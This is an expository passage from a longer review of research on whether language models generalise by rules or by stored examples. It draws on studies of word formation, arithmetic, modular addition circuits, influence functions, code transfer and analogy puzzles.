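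The researchers tested this on ten adjective endings, using only nouns whose rival never occurs in the Pile. They measured GPT-J's confidence as the difference between the logarithms of the real noun's probability and its rival's. With base-10 logarithms, a difference of 2 means that the model gives the real noun a hundred times the probability of its rival. They compared nouns that occur up to ten times with nouns that occur more than a hundred times. GPT-J was more confident about the frequent nouns for every ending and every prompt, even for endings such as -less that almost always take -ness.

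The frequency effect was larger for some endings than for others, and exemplar theory explains why. A rare noun in -ishness has only a weak trace in memory, but its neighbours all take -ness too, so the model already gives -ness a high probability and more exposure to the noun adds little. A rare noun from an adjective in -ive has neighbours of both kinds, so the prediction is uncertain unless the noun itself has a strong trace. Hofmann and colleagues measured how mixed each ending is by its entropy, which is 0 when all its adjectives take the same suffix and 1 when they split evenly. The counts in the first table give an entropy of 0 for -ish, about 0.4 for -able and about 0.9 for -ive. Entropy accounted for 75% of the variation in the frequency effect (r² = 0.75).

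These results clearly contradict theories in which regular words are never stored. They are weaker evidence about new words, because GPT-J had seen every noun in this test. Hofmann and colleagues mention that a model might memorise examples but generalise only by rules. Such a model would also be more confident about words it had seen often. It could even reproduce the link with entropy, because rules for mixed endings are less reliable and the model would rely more on memory there. Janet Pierrehumbert, who co-wrote the paper, said of language models in Ravindran's interview *Q & As with Janet Pierrehumbert* that they "do not use rules", but neither experiment establishes this.

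### Do people count types and models count tokens?

Hofmann and colleagues also asked 22 native English speakers to choose between the invented nouns, and took the majority choice for each word as the human answer. The exemplar model that counts types matched that answer most often, for 76% of adjectives ending in -ive and 64% of those ending in -ous. Counting tokens instead reduced its scores to 70% and 52%. GPT-J scored 63% and 50%, and OpenAI's GPT-4, a much larger model, scored 44% and 40%. The researchers concluded that people ignore how common individual words are when they judge a possible new word, while language models are influenced by it.

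A second comparison supported the same conclusion. People find a rare word such as "precancellation" familiar because they recognise its parts. Across 2,835 rare words, people rated those with recognisable parts as more familiar than the others, while GPT-J gave them slightly lower probabilities. But a word's probability is only an indirect measure of familiarity.

The human majorities are also an unreliable standard. Each word had 11 judges, and the preprint *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) reports their agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.90 on -ish but only 0.10 on -ive and 0.05 on -ous. After -ous, 13 people mostly preferred -ity and nine mostly preferred -ness. For many words, a different group of judges could therefore easily have produced a different majority. The preprint also compares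 GPT-4's choices with those of the psychological models. The exemplar model that counts tokens matched 80% of GPT-4's choices on -ous but only 50% on -ive, which is no better than chance.

An experiment with an artificial language complicates the contrast further. In *Implicit In-Context Learning*, Ma and Xu (2025) repeated a study in which people learned nine invented nouns, some with a regular plural in -ka and the rest with exceptional plurals. The regular nouns appeared more often, so -ka had a larger share of the tokens than of the types. The models read the nouns in short paragraphs in the prompt and then had to form plurals of six new nouns.

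| | Five of nine nouns take -ka | Three of nine nouns take -ka |
|---|---|---|
| Share of types with -ka | 56% | 33% |
| Share of plural tokens with -ka | 75.5% | 59.2% |
| Adults' use of -ka | 65% | 51.7% |
| Children's use of -ka | 91.7% | 16.9% |
| o3-mini's use of -ka | 75.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o's use of -ka | 41.7% | 5.0% |

Adults and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini stayed close to the token shares. GPT-4o, like the children, almost stopped using -ka when most of the nouns were exceptions, which suggests that it was sensitive to types. The samples were small, with 15 runs of each model per condition, but the results show that reliance on token counts varies among language models and also occurs in people.

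### Later tests with invented words

Hofmann and colleagues studied only one way of forming words, mainly in an old model, which made its choices without writing out any reasoning. Later studies have varied each of these conditions, though not all of them can distinguish the use of rules from retrieval.

In *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2026) asked six models and 160 people for the plurals of invented words in English, Spanish, Catalan and Greek. Apart from BERT, an older model that failed throughout, the models were about as accurate as people overall. A language's number of speakers, used as a proxy for the amount of training data, predicted the models' accuracy better than the complexity of its grammar did. Four languages are few for such a comparison, and more data would help both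 a rule learner and an exemplar learner. The invented words were also real words with the first consonant changed, so a model could get "watellites" from a rule or from "satellites". The errors are more informative, because some people and some models turned "sungus" into "sungi", apparently by copying "fungi".

A better test gives models no similar known words to rely on. Wilson and Frank (2026), in *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, taught people and small models (at most 2.8 billion weights) the verb "blorked" in active sentences only. In one experiment, white things always blorked red things, a pattern that fits no English verb. People then placed the nouns as accurately in passive sentences ("has been blorked by") as in active ones, but every model did worse on the passives. When the subjects were humans and the objects were drinks, so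 that "blorked" resembled "drank" or "sipped", several models handled the passive well. The retrieval account predicts this, though here the similarity is in meaning instead of sound. The human result somewhat overstates people's ability, because the researchers excluded 38 of 118 participants, mostly for failing to learn the active pattern.

Small models can also behave as if they had a rule. Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, studied how three models with one to three billion weights choose between "a" and "an". They found a single direction in the models' internal representation of words that separates words starting with a vowel sound from the rest. It correctly classified nearly all the exceptions, such as "hour" and "university", whose first letter is misleading. They then created artificial words that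 differed only along this direction, and moving along it shifted the models' choice from "a" to "an". A single abstract property thus controls the choice for words the models have never seen, much as the condition of a rule would. Kim and Lee don't claim that the models contain a symbolic rule, and changing the same property had little consistent effect when they asked the models directly whether a word began with a vowel sound.

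The choice between "a" and "an" depends on the next sound, with almost no exceptions. The German articles "der", "die" and "das" are messier because they depend on both gender and case. In *Understanding or Memorizing?*, Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026) found weight changes that swapped one article for another in one combination of gender and case. These changes often altered articles in unrelated combinations too, which they took as evidence of partly memorised associations. The spillover could also come from a general mechanism that uses the same weights for articles across combinations.

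Newer models still differ from people in some ways. Bonial, Post and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and other models in *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models*. One test introduced a "glempkit" as a container and then described someone sipping it, so readers had to infer that the person sipped its contents. People preferred such sentences to ones that treated a substance as a container in 94% of cases, and GPT-5.4 did so in 75%. English speakers also say "the cat that was asleep" but avoid "the asleep cat". In another test, people extended this habit to invented adjectives such as "asneld", but even the largest models did not. Copying the behaviour of "asleep" would have produced the human answer, so this failure doesn't fit simple retrieval by sound either.

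None of this shows what a model does when it is told the rule or given time to work one out. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues described the rules of fictional languages to several models without giving examples. For each set, at least one model clearly followed the rules, even though the correct output looked unlike ordinary text. In a revised version of *Large Linguistic Models* (2023), Beguš, Dąbkowski and Rhodes asked models to infer sound rules from data designed to be unlike anything in training. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 correctly identified where the rule applies in 19 of 30 problems, far more than GPT-4 or the other two models. Some of the problems it solved had rules that are rare in human languages.

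## Arithmetic: remembered sums, learned procedures and shortcuts

Hofmann and colleagues could count the real words that resembled each invented one, but they could not remove those words from the training data and retrain GPT-J. With arithmetic, a researcher can easily list every sum of two numbers below 100, train a model on some of them and test it on the rest. These sums are much simpler than the research mathematics that AI models now do, but each has one right answer and can be solved by a procedure that children learn at school.

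### A hole in the addition table

Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, ran this experiment on GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. The 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 form a grid, with one number along each side. The researchers removed a square of 441 sums, with both numbers from 40 to 60, and fine-tuned GPT-2 on the rest. Every number still appeared in the training sums, but no sum combined two numbers from 40 to 60.

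GPT-2 solved the missing sums near the edge of the square but failed on those in the middle, around 50 + 50. When the researchers instead removed sums at random, GPT-2 got 100% of the missing ones right, even though it trained on only 70% of the grid rather than more than 95%. A shortage of training data therefore can't explain the errors in the middle. The difference is that almost every randomly removed sum still has close neighbours in the training data, which a learner with a general rule for addition would not need.

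The size of the square matters for the same reason. GPT-2 solved every sum in a square only ten units wide, where 50 + 50 is six steps from the nearest training sum, 44 + 50. In the larger square, 50 + 50 is eleven steps away. Accuracy fell further as the researchers widened the square to 30 and 40 units. GPT-2 could evidently solve sums a short way beyond those it was trained on. Even this takes more than copying, because neighbouring sums have different answers. Hu and colleagues therefore use "case-based" for any dependence on nearby training cases, whether or not the model literally looks them up.

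Holes also appeared when the researchers moved the square, extended the grid to cover numbers below 500, or evened out how often each digit occurred. They appeared in other tasks too, including a word problem about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits.

### What written steps change

Adding column by column requires remembering far fewer facts than memorizing whole sums. Hu and colleagues therefore trained GPT-2 to write out each column before giving its answer. Accuracy improved for squares at least 20 units wide, and the errors shifted to particular kinds of sum.

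GPT-2 could now solve 42 + 43 but not 47 + 48, although both were missing from its training data. In 42 + 43, the tens column requires 4 + 4 = 8, which the model had seen in the units column of sums such as 14 + 24. In 47 + 48, the units column produces a carry, so the tens column requires 4 + 4 + 1. This step occurs only when both numbers are in the forties and their units add up to ten or more. The researchers had removed all those sums. GPT-2 succeeded when it had seen every step before and failed otherwise.

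Hu and colleagues count this as case-based reasoning too, but it might count as rule use under their own definition. They say that a learner uses rules if it needs only a finite set of basic facts that a reasonable training set can cover. Column addition needs only 200 such facts, because there are 100 pairs of digits, each with or without a carry. GPT-2 seems to have learned the procedure but memorised each step separately, so it could not work out 4 + 4 + 1 from 4 + 4. Writing out the steps meant it had to memorise single columns rather than whole sums.

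### Larger models and unfamiliar digits

The hole is harder to find in models that have had more training. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model from Meta, on addition in base 9, which has no digit 9, so 8 + 1 is written 10. The model showed no clear hole. When they replaced the digits 0 to 8 with the letters A to I, so that the same sum became I + B = BA, the hole reappeared. A model that had learned to extract the rule from examples should have handled both notations. The researchers suspect that the model had learned patterns suited to ordinary digits in its earlier training.

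For OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the researchers used a 700-by-700 grid of base-9 sums and left a square 300 units wide out of the training data. The model still solved 97.5% of the missing sums, compared with almost 100% when the missing sums were chosen at random. The researchers interpret the remaining errors as a sign of case-based reasoning. But the centre of the square is about 150 steps from the nearest training sum, so the 97.5% is surely the more important result. They suggest that stronger models can draw on more distant cases. If cases that far away count as similar, however, removing a square can no longer be used to tell whether a model is retrieving cases or applying a rule.

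An experiment with examples in the prompt gave clearer evidence that a model relies on similar cases. GPT-3.5 received ten worked base-9 sums before each problem, five random and five that differed from the problem by one digit in each number. For all 14 problems tested, hiding the similar examples reduced its accuracy more than hiding the random ones. The researchers chose problems that GPT-3.5 rarely solved without examples, so the result may not apply to familiar tasks.

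### Teaching the rule explicitly

Written steps show a model what to do but not why. Hu and colleagues tried to fix this with rule-following fine-tuning. Each training example contained a short program for column addition, and the model had to quote each line, execute it and write down the new values. For 59 + 13, it takes the last digits, 9 and 3, adds them to a carry of 0, writes 2 and sets the carry to 1. It then repeats the loop with 5 and 1.

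After fine-tuning on 100 such examples, with numbers of one to five digits, GPT-3.5 solved more than 95% of sums with 12-digit numbers. Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned on many more examples, solved about 91% of sums with nine-digit numbers, compared with less than 40% with ordinary written steps. These sums were longer than any in the fine-tuning data, so the models could not have relied on similar examples from that data. GPT-3.5 had a head start, though, because it could already solve 46% of 15-digit sums by answering directly.

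The remaining errors are consistent with the models following a rule. The models always chose the right line of the program but occasionally made a mistake in carrying it out, such as deleting two digits from a list instead of one. People who know a procedure make the same kind of mistake. Accuracy dropped sharply when the training examples did not quote each line as it was used, but leaving the program out of the prompt made little difference.

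We can learn little from this success about whether models find rules by themselves, since the researchers supplied the rule and designed a special format for it. When they put the rules in the prompt without fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 improved on base-9 addition but did worse on ordinary addition than when it answered directly. All these models are now old. *Semantic Deception* (late 2025) describes five-digit addition without distracting context as a simple task for leading models. Other researchers have looked inside models to find out how they add.

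### Adding by rotation

The clearest case of a learned algorithm comes from a tiny network trained only on modular addition, in which the count starts again after a fixed number. Clocks work this way, so five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used a count that restarts after 113 numbers, so 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on 30% of the possible pairs and worked out from its weights how it calculated the answers.

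The network turns each number into an angle, as if placing it on a dial with 113 evenly spaced positions about 3.19° apart. The number 100 is at 318.6° and 50 is at 159.3°, so adding the angles gives 477.9°. Because a full turn leads back to the start of the dial, this is the same position as 117.9°, which is 37.

A network can't turn a dial, so it stores the sine and cosine of each angle and combines them with a formula from school trigonometry:

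cos(x + y) = cos x × cos y − sin x × sin y

A similar formula gives the sine. The network then scores each answer from 0 to 112 by the cosine of the difference between the answer's angle and the sum's angle. This cosine is 1 when the two angles match and smaller otherwise.

On a single slow dial, 37 and 38 are so close that their scores hardly differ. The network therefore adds up the scores from five faster dials, which make 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 full turns as the number goes from 0 to 113. The table shows the scores for three possible answers to 100 + 50, with the five dials weighted equally for simplicity.

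| Possible answer | One slow dial | Dial with 14 turns | All five fast dials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 5.00 |
| 38 | 0.998 | 0.712 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 0.903 | 0.998 | 1.40 |

The dial with 14 turns points in clearly different directions for 37 and 38, but in nearly the same direction for 37 and 45. Together, the other dials separate 37 from 45, and only the right answer gets the full score from all five.

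Nanda and colleagues confirmed the explanation by altering the network. Removing the five frequencies reduced its accuracy to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved its performance. Early in training, the network memorised the training pairs and failed on all others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. The rotation circuit had been growing gradually before the jump, so for a time the network contained both memorised answers and a general procedure. The jump came when weight decay, a training setting that keeps weights small, removed the memorised answers.

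Even this procedure may depend on which cases the network sees. Hu and colleagues trained five similar networks to add numbers on a count that restarts after 59, leaving out a square block of 8% of the pairs. The networks made errors on pairs in that block, although the same settings gave 100% accuracy when the pairs were split at random between training and testing. Rotation works for every pair, so a network that had fully learned it would have made no such errors. The researchers did not examine the weights, so these networks may have learned an incomplete version of rotation or something else. Both are plausible, since *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which changing only the training settings produced different circuits for this task.

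### A bag of heuristics

General language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four of these models in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, including Llama3-8B and GPT-J, the model from the experiments on -ity and -ness. The models had to answer immediately, without writing out any steps.

To find which components mattered, the researchers ran a problem such as 226 − 68, replaced one component's activity with its activity on a different problem, and checked whether the answer changed. In Llama3-8B, a few components copied the numbers and the operator to the position where the answer would appear. In the later layers, neurons (single units of the network, whose activity is one number) then raised the probabilities of particular answers. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of these layers were enough to calculate the answers.

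Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One becomes active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and makes those numbers more likely as answers. Others respond when, for example, the first number is even. No single neuron encodes the fact that 226 − 68 is 158, but their effects add up. Suppose one neuron makes answers from 150 to 180 more likely, another does the same for answers from 140 to 165, and a third for answers ending in 8. The only answer that all three make more likely is 158. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and their sorting program matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such pattern.

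They then switched off all the neurons for one heuristic at a time. On problems that fitted the heuristic, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, a larger drop than on other problems. Other heuristics still supported the right answer, which kept accuracy from falling further. When they instead switched off neurons from the heuristics that applied to each problem, accuracy fell much more, and in one model removing 25 neurons per layer brought it close to zero. The mechanism also explains some mistakes. Problems that Llama3-8B got wrong had no shortage of relevant neurons, but together those neurons gave the right answer slightly less support.

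A bag of heuristics falls between the accounts in the first section. Each heuristic has a condition and an effect, like a rule, and covers many sums that the model may never have seen. But the model reaches its answer by adding up the partial contributions of many heuristics, as in an exemplar model, with no guarantee that the result will be right for new kinds of numbers. The same concern about shortcuts applies to models that predict orbits. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the categories of heuristics by looking for patterns that people can recognise, and that their models read a number such as 226 as one unit. A model that reads each digit separately might work differently.

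Some researchers think language models add with something closer to an algorithm. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) found that three models represent numbers along a helix, which combines circles with a straight line, and concluded that they add by rotation, as the small networks do. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) contrasts this line of work with evidence that large models good at ordinary addition fail when the digits are replaced with unfamiliar symbols or the two numbers are swapped. The descriptions of addition as rotation and as a collection of shortcuts partly overlap. A circle that repeats every ten numbers represents the last digit, and a neuron that favours answers ending in 8 responds to one position on that circle. The descriptions differ on whether such parts form a single procedure.

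Anthropic found a mixture of this kind in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one that estimates the size of the answer and one that works out its last digit. A number somewhere in the low nineties that ends in 5 must be 95. The part that responds to last digits of 6 and 9 also became active outside sums, for example when Claude was predicting the year of a journal volume from its number. Claude can therefore use remembered facts about digits in situations that look nothing like an addition problem.

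When asked how it got 95, Claude described the school method of adding the units and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from people's explanations but had to develop its own way of doing it. Claude's explanation is therefore poor evidence of how it added the numbers. The tracing method has limits too, because it captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, and some of what it shows may be an artifact of the tools.

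### Which documents influence an answer

Another way to look for retrieval is to ask which training documents an answer depends on. The direct method would be to remove one document, train the model again and see whether the answer becomes less likely. Nobody can afford to do this for millions of documents. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the result without retraining:

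influence ≈ (shift in the weights caused by the document) · (direction in which the answer becomes more likely)

Both terms are lists with one number per weight. The dot means multiplying the lists item by item and adding the products. The score is positive if learning more from the document would make the answer more likely. A score of 1 means the logarithm of the answer's probability rises by 1, which multiplies the probability by about 2.7. The first term is hard to compute because changing one weight affects the best values of the others. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) found an approximation that works for models with up to 52 billion weights.

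"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" found that larger models generalise more abstractly from their training text. Surprisingly, though, a text's influence fell almost to zero when its key phrases came in the opposite order. Someone who understood the text should benefit from it in either order.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used the technique to compare reasoning with recall. For two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion weights, they ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on the answers to 80 questions per model. Forty questions were factual, such as which mountain is tallest. The other forty required simple mathematics with written steps, such as working out (7 − 4) × 7 or finding the slope of a line through two points.

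The researchers searched the 500 most influential documents for each question to see whether they contained the answer.

| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion weights | 30% | 0% |

For reasoning questions, even documents that contained the intermediate steps rarely ranked among the most influential, although the researchers found steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions elsewhere in the sample. The influential documents more often showed how to solve that type of problem. For slopes, they included program code and textbook exercises with the formula (y₂ − y₁) ÷ (x₂ − x₁), and for the larger model at least one such document appeared in the top 100 for every slope question. Documents that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others,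 whereas each factual question mostly depended on its own set of documents.

This is strong evidence against the idea that the models retrieved finished answers, but it does not establish that they applied a rule in Hahn and Chater's sense. Many influential documents contained worked solutions to similar problems with other numbers, and a model could learn from these by structural analogy, carrying the method over from one example to another. The result also fits the experiments by Hu and colleagues better than it first appears to, because once GPT-2 wrote out its work, it too needed to have seen the steps before more than the sums.

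The sample covered only a small part of the training data, so the most influential documents may lie outside it. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely because the documents they found were clearly relevant. They also ignored later fine-tuning and tested only types of problem that the models solved at least 80% of the time. The technique itself, influence functions, is more controversial. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that it performed poorly in most of its tests, partly because a change in a model's weights doesn't always change its behaviour. Ruis and colleagues checked the technique on a smaller scale by removing the most influential documents from a fine-tuning set and retraining. Accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number at random.

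### Procedures in a new format

If models learn procedures, they should be able to use them in forms other than the one they learned. *Programming by Backprop* (Cook, Sapora, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model can learn to run a program by training on its code alone. The researchers first trained models on the code of 100 invented functions together with worked examples, to teach them how code relates to results. They then added the code of 100 other functions to the training, without examples, and asked the models for the results of those functions on particular inputs.

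Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, answered 37% of these questions correctly. One piece of code was as useful as up to 100 worked examples. Each stage of training achieved little or nothing on its own. Models were more reliable when the code was in the prompt, so their weights held at best an imperfect copy of the procedure.

The same researchers taught GPT-4o new ciphers that shift each letter along the alphabet. Some shifts are much more common than others in text on the web, and the researchers copied this imbalance in their worked examples. A model trained on the examples did worse on the rare shifts, as an exemplar account predicts. A model trained on the code handled different shifts better, and training on both gave the best results.

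Carrying a procedure over from code to everyday language is harder. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) used planning problems where the answer is the shortest time in which someone can finish a task, such as preparing a salad, when some steps can run in parallel. They wrote each problem in ordinary language, as a graph of connected steps and as Python code. Models with up to 8 billion weights learned the format they trained on but did not reliably improve on the others, even though the same calculation solves all three.

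The order of training made a large difference. A small model that trained first on graphs and then on ordinary language solved 78% of the ordinary-language problems, compared with 70% after the same amount of training on ordinary language alone. With the order reversed, it solved only 43%.

Newer and larger models seem better at such transfer, at least between programming languages. Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, studied models such as Google's Gemma-4-31B. They measured how the model's internal activity changes when a prompt asks for the product of a number's digits instead of their sum, using only prompts about languages other than the target language. When they added this difference to the model's activity as it prepared to write in the target language, it usually wrote the product program in that language.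 They could also change the programming language this way, and could often make both changes at once. The model therefore represents what a program does separately from the language it is written in. Pythia-6.9B, an older model with little training on code, showed no such separation.

Christensen and colleagues also fine-tuned models on a single invented algorithm in Python, and the models could then sometimes write it in several other languages. The contrast with the results of Lin and colleagues may come from the size of the models, or from programming languages being more similar to each other than code is to everyday speech. Christensen and colleagues selected tasks that their models could already do under the test conditions, so their success rates don't show how often transfer works in general.

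Their last experiment tested copying directly. They showed Gemma-4-31B an example program and asked for a program in the same language. When the model could look back at the example, it copied it exactly in 39 of 40 attempts. When they blocked its access to the example after it had read it, it wrote a correct program in 31 of 40 attempts, none of them identical to the example. RWKV-7, which compresses everything it reads into a running memory, still reproduced the example exactly in 35 of 40 attempts from that memory alone.

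## Puzzles designed to be new: letter strings and coloured grids

Sums and computer programs are so common on the web that a language model has nearly always been trained on similar ones. Some researchers therefore invent puzzles that need almost no background knowledge and follow rules made up for the puzzle. The two best-known kinds are letter-string analogies, which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter pioneered in 1984, and the coloured grids of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC).

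### A shuffled alphabet

In a typical letter-string puzzle, abc changes to abd, and the solver has to say what ijk changes to. Most people answer ijl, because the last letter of abc moved one place along the alphabet. Someone who answers ijd has also followed a rule, which is to replace the last letter with d. Researchers call this the literal rule and usually mark the answer wrong, although nothing in the puzzle excludes it.

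A model might have read a discussion of this puzzle. To make that less helpful, researchers shuffle the alphabet and give the new order with the question. Suppose part of the new order is h q d m t r x. If hqd changes to hqm, what does mtr change to? The letter after d is now m and the letter after r is x, so the answer is mtx. A solver who mistakenly used the ordinary alphabet would answer mts, and the literal rule would give mtm.

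These tests, which researchers call counterfactual tasks, keep a familiar task but change one of its conventions. The base-9 sums in the experiments by Hu and colleagues are another example. A solver who relies on stored cases should do worse after the change, while one who has a general idea of "the next letter" needs only the new order of the alphabet. This assumes that the altered version is no harder in any other way.

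### The dispute about counting

In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave letter strings and several other kinds of analogy to GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. Holyoak had run the experiments with the fortress and the tumour more than forty years earlier. GPT-3 solved the letter strings better than college students did, according to the account of the dispute by Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?*

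Damian Hodel and Jevin West replied the same year that GPT-3 did worse when they shuffled the alphabet. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then compared GPT models with adults. With the ordinary alphabet, the models solved about 60% of the puzzles, somewhat fewer than the adults did. As a retrieval account predicts, shuffling the letters lowered the models' scores but not the adults', and the models had great difficulty with an alphabet made of symbols.

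Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, offered another explanation. A shuffled alphabet adds a separate task, because the solver has to find r in the printed list, work out its position and read off the next letter. Language models of the time were bad at counting through lists. GPT-4 correctly identified the distance between two letters of a shuffled alphabet only 10.8% of the time, even though the letters were never more than two places apart.

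To test this explanation, Webb and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. GPT-4 alone solved 21.7% of the shuffled puzzles, while the version with code did about as well as people. It used code only to convert letters into positions, although nobody had told it to do this. When the researchers told the same version not to run code, its score dropped to 22.5%, so the improvement must have come from the code. Letting GPT-4 write out its reasoning also helped, but it still did worse than both people and the version with code.

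Webb and colleagues discuss an objection to their own result, that code reduces the puzzle to an ordinary number sequence, and GPT-4 had surely seen plenty of those. Code turns hqd into 1 2 3 and hqm into 1 2 4, so mtr becomes 4 5 6 and the answer is 4 5 7. They reply that people also solve unfamiliar problems by redescribing them in familiar terms, and that GPT-4 found this redescription by itself. The reply is fair, since finding a useful redescription was the hard part for Gick and Holyoak's students too. But it doesn't show how GPT-4 would do on a puzzle that can't be turned into anything familiar.

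### Children, adults and three alphabets

Stevenson and colleagues, who include Mitchell, gave 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four models from 2024 the same five transformations in the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and a made-up list of keyboard symbols. The symbols %, ! and ^ are consecutive in that list, so changing "@ %" to "@ ^" moves the second symbol two places along.

| Solver | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
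|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

The unfamiliar alphabets made no detectable difference to the children or the adults, but every model got worse at each step. GPT-4o did far better than the children with ordinary letters but clearly worse with symbols.

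The researchers checked whether trouble with counting explained the drop by asking the models directly which symbol came one or two places before or after another. Claude 3.5 did about equally well in all three alphabets, yet its score on the analogies fell from 68% to 46%. GPT-4o also answered the direct questions well in Greek, where its analogy score had already fallen. Trouble finding a neighbouring symbol therefore can't fully explain the drop for these two models, though it might for Llama, since that model failed with symbols on both tasks.

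A further test presented each transformation separately. All the models could repeat a symbol in any alphabet, which requires no knowledge of the order, but they had trouble finding the previous symbol or the one two places after in the symbol list. Stevenson and colleagues conclude that the models could not form the idea of a new ordered alphabet on the spot. The results also fit a milder reading, that the models could find a neighbour when that was their only task but made mistakes when they also had to work out which change the puzzle called for.

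The comparison favours people in two ways. The models had to answer within ten tokens, which ruled out the written steps and code that had helped GPT-4. The transformations also came in the same order in every alphabet, so people may have applied lessons from the Latin puzzles to the later ones. The models could see their earlier answers too, but evidently gained less from them. The results therefore show how 2024 models handled a new alphabet when they had to give a single quick answer. Larger models did much better with the symbols than smaller ones from the same companies, so the weakness was already shrinking.

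Depending on the model, between 5% and 21% of answers were wrong because they followed the literal rule, which no child or adult used. On the harder shuffled puzzles, however, Webb and colleagues found that 38% of GPT-4's errors followed a valid alternative rule, almost the same as the 39% that Lewis and Mitchell had found for people. Many answers that count as failures of analogy therefore consistently apply a rule that the experimenter did not have in mind.

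### Which features matter

The alphabet puzzles involve only a few relations, and the solver knows in advance that order matters. Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, made solvers find the relevant features themselves. One puzzle pairs "horse" and "cat" with four asterisks each, "ant" and "bee" with six exclamation marks each, "chicken" with two exclamation marks and "spider" with eight. "Human" should be two asterisks, because the symbol shows whether the animal is a mammal and the number of symbols shows how many legs it has. Stored text is unlikely to pair animals with such strings, and an animal has dozens of other features that a solver could try.

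The best model matched people in every version of this task and beat them on the versions that combined several features. In a companion experiment with simpler relations, the best models also matched people, but changing the order of the examples or adding an irrelevant one ("pillow" stands for A P) reduced their performance more than it reduced people's. Neither change alters the relations, so a solver who had mapped the structure should have been able to ignore both. Musker and colleagues infer that the models probably solve these problems differently from people.

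### Relations inside the models

One long-standing theory treats relations between words as directions in space. If each word is a point, the step from A to B represents their relation, and the same step from C should lead to the answer:

D ≈ C + (B − A)

Suppose "man" is at (2, 1), "king" at (5, 1) and "woman" at (2, 4). The step from "man" to "king" is (3, 0), and adding it to "woman" gives (5, 4), where "queen" should be. If it is there, the four points form a parallelogram. The rival theory is that the solver just retrieves a word close to the third word, here "woman". Earlier research had found that closeness predicted people's answers better than the parallelogram did.

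Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, gave six models 846 analogy problems and asked people to rate the answers. For "novice is to inexperience as child is to", people most often answered "youth", which is close in meaning to "child". Models answered "immaturity", which preserves the relation better. Raters scored five of the six models' answers higher than people's, by up to 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. This advantage disappeared when the researchers compared only the most common answers, so people's average was lower mainly because many of their less common answers were poor.

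The models' answers also fitted the parallelogram better than people's did. This fit helped to explain the higher ratings, but closeness did not. However, Liu and colleagues measured the distances in a separate word space called GloVe, not inside the models, so a model's answers could form parallelograms in GloVe even if the model never calculated one.

In *The Curious Case of Analogies*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) studied the internal workings of three open models with 7 to 14 billion weights. They used problems such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to" (George Orwell). They kept only problems for which a model named both authors correctly when asked directly, and dropped those it could answer without "Jane Austen" in the prompt. A wrong answer on the remaining problems was therefore a failure of analogy, not of knowledge.

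The researchers then copied the model's internal activity at one word into a second prompt, which led the model to describe that activity. Facts about Austen and *1984* appeared in the descriptions whether or not the model had answered correctly, but the relation "author of" appeared much less often when it had answered wrongly. The relation thus seems to be something a model can have or lack separately from those facts, as a structural account of analogy requires.

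Models sometimes found the relation in an analogy but failed to apply it. When Lee and colleagues replaced the first pair in a failed problem with a pair from a solved one, the model's answer changed in at most 38.4% of cases. In up to 38.1% of the remaining cases, they could correct the answer by moving internal activity to or from the linking word "as". People usually have more trouble finding the relation than applying it.

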